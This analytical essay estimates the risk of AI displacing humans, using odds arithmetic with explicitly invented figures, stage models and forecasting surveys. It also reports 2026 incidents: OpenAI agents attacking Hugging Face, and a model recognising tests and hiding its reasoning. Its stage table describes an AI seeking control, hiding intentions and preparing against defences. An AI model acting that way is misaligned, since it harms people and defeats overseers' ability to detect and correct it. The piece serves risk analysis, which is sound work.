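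On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, asking a court to force the company to change how it develops and tests its models. He argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI responds that it published a detailed report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards. It also says the suit singles it out for a problem that "every major AI lab" has identified, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). If OpenAI is right about the other labs, the case for rules that bind the whole industry is stronger, because a company that pauses alone mostly gives its rivals time to catch up.

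Each reading seems correct about a different part of the response. Once people at OpenAI understood what had happened, they acted quickly and made some sacrifices to do so. They were much slower to understand it, and affected people outside the company depended on it to tell them. The Australian government, for example, could not respond to the Medicare incident for 84 days. On this record, people did fairly well at acting on a visible failure but poorly at noticing a quiet one.

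It is weaker evidence on whether people could keep up a response for years. The longest pause lasted less than eight weeks. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", and Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that it might be the last one people get. That is only a personal judgement, but the tests of GPT-6.2 Astra give it some support. If later models recognise tests more reliably and hide their reasoning better, their failures will be less obvious than the July attack and more like the wallet, which nobody noticed until September.

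## Turning the adjustments into an estimate

The base rate comes from contests in which neither side could plan. Before it applies to a contest in which both can, it needs two corrections, one for the challenger's planning and one for the incumbent's. The simplest method is to write the base rate as odds and multiply by a factor for each correction. The numbers in the worked examples are invented for illustration and are not estimates of the real risk from AI.

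### Multiplying the odds

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A base rate of 10% therefore means odds of 0.1 / 0.9, or 1 to 9. If C is the factor for the challenger's planning and I is the factor for the incumbent's, then

final odds = base odds × C × I

C is above 1 if planning helps the challenger, and I is below 1 if planning helps the incumbent. Odds of o convert back to a probability of o / (1 + o).

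| Base rate (invented) | C (invented) | I (invented) | Final odds | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 1/5 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 10% | 10 | 1/2 | 5 to 9 | about 36% |
| 10% | 2 | 1/10 | 1 to 45 | about 2% |

Odds are better than probabilities here because multiplying a probability can give an impossible answer, such as 200% for twenty times 10%. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and multiplying those odds by twenty gives 20 to 9, or about 69%.

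Anyone who applies the record of rats and weeds directly to AI must assume either that planning makes no difference or that the two effects cancel, as in the first row, which would be a coincidence. The other two rows start from the same base rate and differ only in how much planning helps each side, yet one estimate is 16 times the other. The estimate also depends on the base rate. If it were 0.6%, the share of established alien species known to have caused a local extinction, the factors in the second row would give about 3% instead of 36%.

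The earlier guesses were that human planning might prevent between a tenth and two-thirds of displacements. With a base rate of 10%, I would then be between about 0.9 and 0.3. The values of 1/5 and 1/10 in the table are therefore more optimistic about people than any of those guesses.

There is even less evidence for estimating C, which should be an average over all the planners that might appear, including harmless ones. In the earlier example, where only one planner in five had hostile goals, planning raised the average chance of displacement from 5% to 7%, so C is only about 1.4.

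### Why the two factors are not independent

Multiplying C by I assumes that the benefit each side gets from planning doesn't depend on whether the other side plans, which is unlikely. If human planning divides the odds by five against a challenger that can't hide, such as a rat, it might only halve them against a challenger that can predict and avoid inspections. With C at 5, the estimate would then be 22% instead of 10%.

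The dependence can also favour people. If they expect deception and test for it, they might reduce C from 5 to 2. With I at 1/5, the estimate would then be about 4%.

A third factor, K, can represent whatever changes because both sides plan:

final odds = base odds × C × I × K

K is 2.5 in the first example, because human planning has become less useful, and 0.4 in the second, because the challenger's planning has. We can't estimate K from invasions or eradication campaigns, because at most one side planned in them. We could in principle estimate it from the contests between human societies, but there are too few.

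Bargaining further complicates the estimate because it may prevent the contest altogether. Suppose a contest would have a 36% chance of ending in human loss of control, and half of those losses would end in extinction. Without bargaining, the chance of extinction is 18%. Now suppose the two sides have a 40% chance of reaching a lasting settlement, and half of those settlements would give AI control but none would end in extinction. The chance of extinction falls to 0.6 × 18%, or about 11%, but the chance of losing control rises to 0.6 × 36% + 0.4 × 50%, or about 42%. Because one risk falls while the other rises, no single factor can account for both changes. The settlement also has to last, which is doubtful when nobody can hold the stronger side to its promises.

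### An estimate by stages

A second method follows the contest from the beginning. To displace people deliberately, an AI system has to seek control, escape early detection and then prevail. Planning can affect all three stages.

| Stage | How the system's planning matters | How people's planning matters |
|---|---|---|
| The system seeks control | It may see that control would help with some other goal, or that trying is too risky | They can decide what to build, train against such goals, or offer a bargain worth keeping |
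| It escapes early detection | It may recognise tests and hide its intentions | They can vary the tests, search old records and let outsiders look |
| It prevails | It may choose its moment and prepare for defences that don't exist yet | They can limit its access, rehearse a shutdown and keep the ability to manage without it |

The chance of displacement is the product of the three chances, provided that each is estimated on the assumption that the earlier stages have happened. For systems that can't plan, "seeks control" in the next table means only that they start to spread at people's expense.

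| Invented example | Seeks control | Escapes early detection | Prevails | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side plans | 25% | 80% | 50% | 10% |
| Only the challenger plans | 40% | 90% | 80% | 29% |
| Only the incumbent plans | 20% | 30% | 30% | 2% |
| Both plan | 30% | 60% | 50% | 9% |

We can check these figures against the odds method. The challenger's planning alone multiplies the odds by about 3.6, and the incumbent's alone divides them by about 6. Multiplying the two factors would give a chance of about 6% when both plan, but working through the stages gives 9%. They differ because people catch 40% of systems that hide and 70% of systems that can't hide, so K is about 1.5.

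The stages are useful mainly because different evidence bears on each. For example, we can learn something about the second stage from the delays in noticing the incidents of 2026, but very little about the third.

The simple product leaves out some ways to lose. A system that people detect early may still win. If it had a 10% chance of doing so, the 9% would become about 10%. Several systems may also try. Three independent attempts with a 9% chance each would give a 25% chance that at least one succeeds, although people would probably learn from the first failure. People could also lose control gradually, without any system trying to take it. If that had an independent 10% chance, the chance of losing control either gradually or to a single attempt would be 1 − 0.91 × 0.90, or about 18%.

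A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here’s Why*, shows how much an estimate can depend on what is done after the stages. It lists 11 claims, such as "AI won't be a physical threat", each of which would contradict the case for doom. Combining the chances that they are wrong gives a 42.22% chance of doom. A year earlier, the author had reached 37.5% this way, then cut it to 3.38% with several "Bayes factors", one of them based on the failure of past predictions that the world would end. The new post calls those factors a mistake. It instead averages the 42.22% with a 0.88% forecast from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and gives their forecast 60% of the weight, which produces the 17.42%.

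The author admits that this weight is largely arbitrary. Giving superforecasters the 80% weight they had the year before would lower the estimate to about 9%. Keeping the weight at 60% but averaging the logarithms of the odds would give about 5%. The two decimal places in 17.42% therefore don't indicate how accurate it is.

### Common mistakes and how to spot them

The easiest mistake to spot is adjusting for only one side's actions. Starting from 10%, someone who considers only that AI could hide, wait and copy itself might multiply the odds by 10 and get 53%. Someone who considers only that people would notice and switch it off might divide the odds by 10 instead, and get 1%. A reader can ask how the other side would respond, and whether that would change the estimate.

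Counting intelligence and foresight twice is harder to notice, because each factor can look reasonable by itself. Suppose somebody multiplies the odds by 5 because AI is intelligent, by 5 again because it can plan, and by 3 because it can deceive. This raises 10% to 89%. If all three factors mostly describe the ability to predict and outwit people, one factor of 5 would be enough, and the answer would be 36%. The usual sign of double counting is that the same story supports two factors. A separate factor for foresight can be right, because foresight and intelligence differ, but it should cover only what planning adds to a system that is already intelligent. Double counting can also start with the base rate. Humans could plan, so a rate based on the species they exterminated already includes the effect of C.

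The 88% success rate of campaigns to eradicate invasive vertebrates comes mostly from small islands, so using it as a general measure of human competence is another mistake. Doing so would cut a 10% risk to 1.2%. For a challenger that is already widespread, the earlier guess was that planning prevents about 12% of displacements, which would lower the risk only to 8.8%. A success rate above 80% is suspect if the size of the territory isn't given.

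When an argument mixes extinction with loss of control, its wording usually changes along the way. Someone might start with the rate at which alien species cause extinctions, raise it because AI could gain influence over firms and governments, and conclude that humans may die out. The second step is about control, so the result is not a probability of either outcome. Even careful estimates do this to some extent. *My P(doom) is 17.42%* forecasts a 0.88% chance that AI will cause the death of at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, and acknowledges that this is a weaker condition than extinction.

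People also treat a wide range as a low probability. Someone who can't decide between 2%, 10% and 36%, and thinks them equally likely, has an average estimate of 16%. Not knowing the answer doesn't justify calling the risk negligible, or calling it 50%. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a brief from a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests judging the strength of the evidence that a risk will occur separately from the strength of the evidence that it won't. If the evidence is weak on both sides, the estimate should be a wide range. A low probability requires good evidence against the outcome, or a good base rate.

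### The case for discarding the base rate

Perhaps no base rate is good enough to use. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued this about forecasts of advanced AI for two decades, mainly against the economist Robin Hanson. They disagree about the "outside view", which means predicting an outcome from similar past cases and ignoring the details of the new one. The "inside view" starts from those details.

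In the blog post *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky accepts that the outside view sometimes works better. In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays 10 days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When asked, they said they had finished earlier assignments one day early too. They would have predicted more accurately by ignoring their plans and answering one day. But the new essay here resembled the old ones about as closely as the old ones resembled each other. Yudkowsky compares this to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar ones.

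Advanced AI has no such barrel, so people argue about which past cases resemble it:

| Reference class | Who proposed it | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs that a new world is coming | A commenter on Yudkowsky's site | Nothing much, because such beliefs have supposedly always been wrong |
| Jumps in the rate of growth: animal brains, humans, farming and industry | Hanson | A new era in which the economy doubles every week or two |
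| Changes in what produces complex designs: the first life, then human designers | Yudkowsky, if he had to choose | A much larger change than past trends suggest |

Yudkowsky calls this "reference class tennis", because each side can answer the other's class with a new one. Everyone would know which class AI belonged to only after the event. In an earlier email exchange with Hanson, Yudkowsky went further, arguing that an outside view needs cases that are almost independent and identically distributed (*Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, 2005). He added that people tend to choose an analogy after they have decided what the answer should be. Hanson replied that the article they were discussing contained nothing about needing such data.

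The argument from evolutionary replacement is vulnerable to this criticism. The invasion records alone gave rates from 0.03% to 60%, and the alarming and reassuring arguments start from different reference classes. Yudkowsky would abandon the analogies and reason about causes, even if this allows only weak and vague predictions.

Hanson answered in the comments that the inside and outside views differ only in degree, since both summarise the world with abstractions. He asked how reliable Yudkowsky's own abstractions, such as "intelligence" and "self-improving", had been when other people used them to make forecasts. This is also a fair challenge to the method by stages, because "seeks control" is an abstraction too, and nobody has a track record of estimating how often AI systems will seek control.

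Yudkowsky seems right that no reference class can settle the matter. But even a weak base rate is useful, because it shows how large an adjustment someone has to justify. To get from a base rate of 0.6% to a probability of 50%, the odds have to rise by a factor of about 166. Anyone who attributes that rise to planning has to defend a factor of that size or explain why 0.6% is the wrong place to start, and saying only that AI is unprecedented does neither.

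A weak base rate also changes quickly when better evidence arrives. If we treat a 10% rate as 1 displacement in 10 relevant cases, and 10 more relevant cases include 5 displacements, the rate becomes 6 in 20, or 30%. If we had treated the 10% as 100 displacements in 1,000 cases, the same evidence would raise it only to 10.4%. The mistake that worries Yudkowsky is closer to the second calculation, because it treats a doubtful analogy like a thousand solid cases.

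Forecasting records give each side some support. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 experts and superforecasters. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the first 38 questions with known answers. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue. But many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

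### How forecasters disagreed about the human response

The institute also studied why people who have thought hard about AI risk disagree about it (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). In an experiment in April and May 2023, just after the release of GPT-4, 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, spent eight weeks reading each other's arguments, debating online and in video calls, and making forecasts.

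The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
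| Nobody develops powerful AI by 2100 | 10% | 12% |
| Powerful AI exists by 2100, but people do not deploy it widely | 20.4% | 4% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force deciding the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The two groups' final odds of catastrophe differ by a factor of about 200, although they almost agreed on whether powerful AI would exist. Rosenberg and colleagues trace the gap mainly to four disagreements: how long AI will take to surpass people in every relevant way, how often it will develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond.

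The sceptics expected people to react as the danger grew. Powerful AI might exist without being widely deployed, whether because of coordinated decisions, high costs or something else, and the sceptics thought this five times as likely as the concerned group did. But this difference can't explain much of the gap, because if the concerned group had accepted the sceptics' figure and changed nothing else, its 20% estimate would have fallen only to about 17%. The sceptics must also have expected people to control the AI they deployed, or expected that AI to be much less dangerous.

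Six members of the concerned group lowered their forecasts during the project, and three of them gave the policy response to AI as their reason. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because public concern had made a slowdown more likely. Another went from 25% to 20%. The third went from 21% to 18% after thinking about regulation, which had hardly featured in that person's original model, so they had apparently been correcting mostly for one side. These changes multiply the odds by about 0.3, 0.75 and 0.8, which are within the range suggested earlier for human planning. But they are only three people's opinions, and the first factor also reflects that person's other reasons.

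Concerned participants had often predicted that particular new policies would not change their forecasts much. Rosenberg and colleagues note that this seems inconsistent with what several of these participants then did. People may therefore find it hard to say in advance how much weight to give a human response.

The groups also started from different reference classes. The concerned group began with the extinctions that followed the arrival of humans, such as those of large mammals on most continents. The sceptics began with the observation that the world usually changes slowly. One of the six who lowered their forecasts did so after learning more about how often humans had driven other species extinct.

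The two groups also reasoned about stages in opposite directions. Many sceptics thought a catastrophe would need a long chain of things to go wrong, while many in the concerned group thought survival would need a long chain of things to go right. One participant called these styles "default-success" and "default-failure". If each chain has six steps and each step has a 70% chance, the first style gives a 12% chance of catastrophe and the second gives a 12% chance of survival. Which style fits depends on which side has alternatives. A catastrophe needs many failures if people have several defences and any one is enough, but survival needs many successes if an AI system has several routes to control and people must block them all.

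These medians don't represent expert opinion in general, because Rosenberg and colleagues chose people who already disagreed. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, objected to the focus on extinction. That reader shared most of the concerned group's views but thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general.

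Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion in the 2022 tournament hardly changed either side's views. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, also finds, like the earlier study, that the two sides differ mainly in their forecasts and their models of cause and effect, not in their morals. Forecasters' track records don't show which side is right either, because when the Forecasting Research Institute checked the first results of its tournament, it found almost no correlation between accuracy on short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risks.

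The institute asked a related question in a survey that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives experts' median forecasts of a catastrophe in which AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years:

| By the end of | If AI progresses slowly to 2030 | If AI progresses rapidly to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
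| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2023, because the outcome is different and the experts had to assume a particular speed of progress. The rise from 2% to 10% multiplies the odds by about 5.4, but that is not an estimate of C, since faster progress also gives people less time to respond. Adding a separate factor for planning would count part of the effect twice.

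Forecasters still disagree about how people would respond. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is riskier because it leaves less time to adapt, but only some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before 10% of humanity had died. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count because the models were already out. The survey also came a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the forecasts don't reflect that warning or the pauses that followed.
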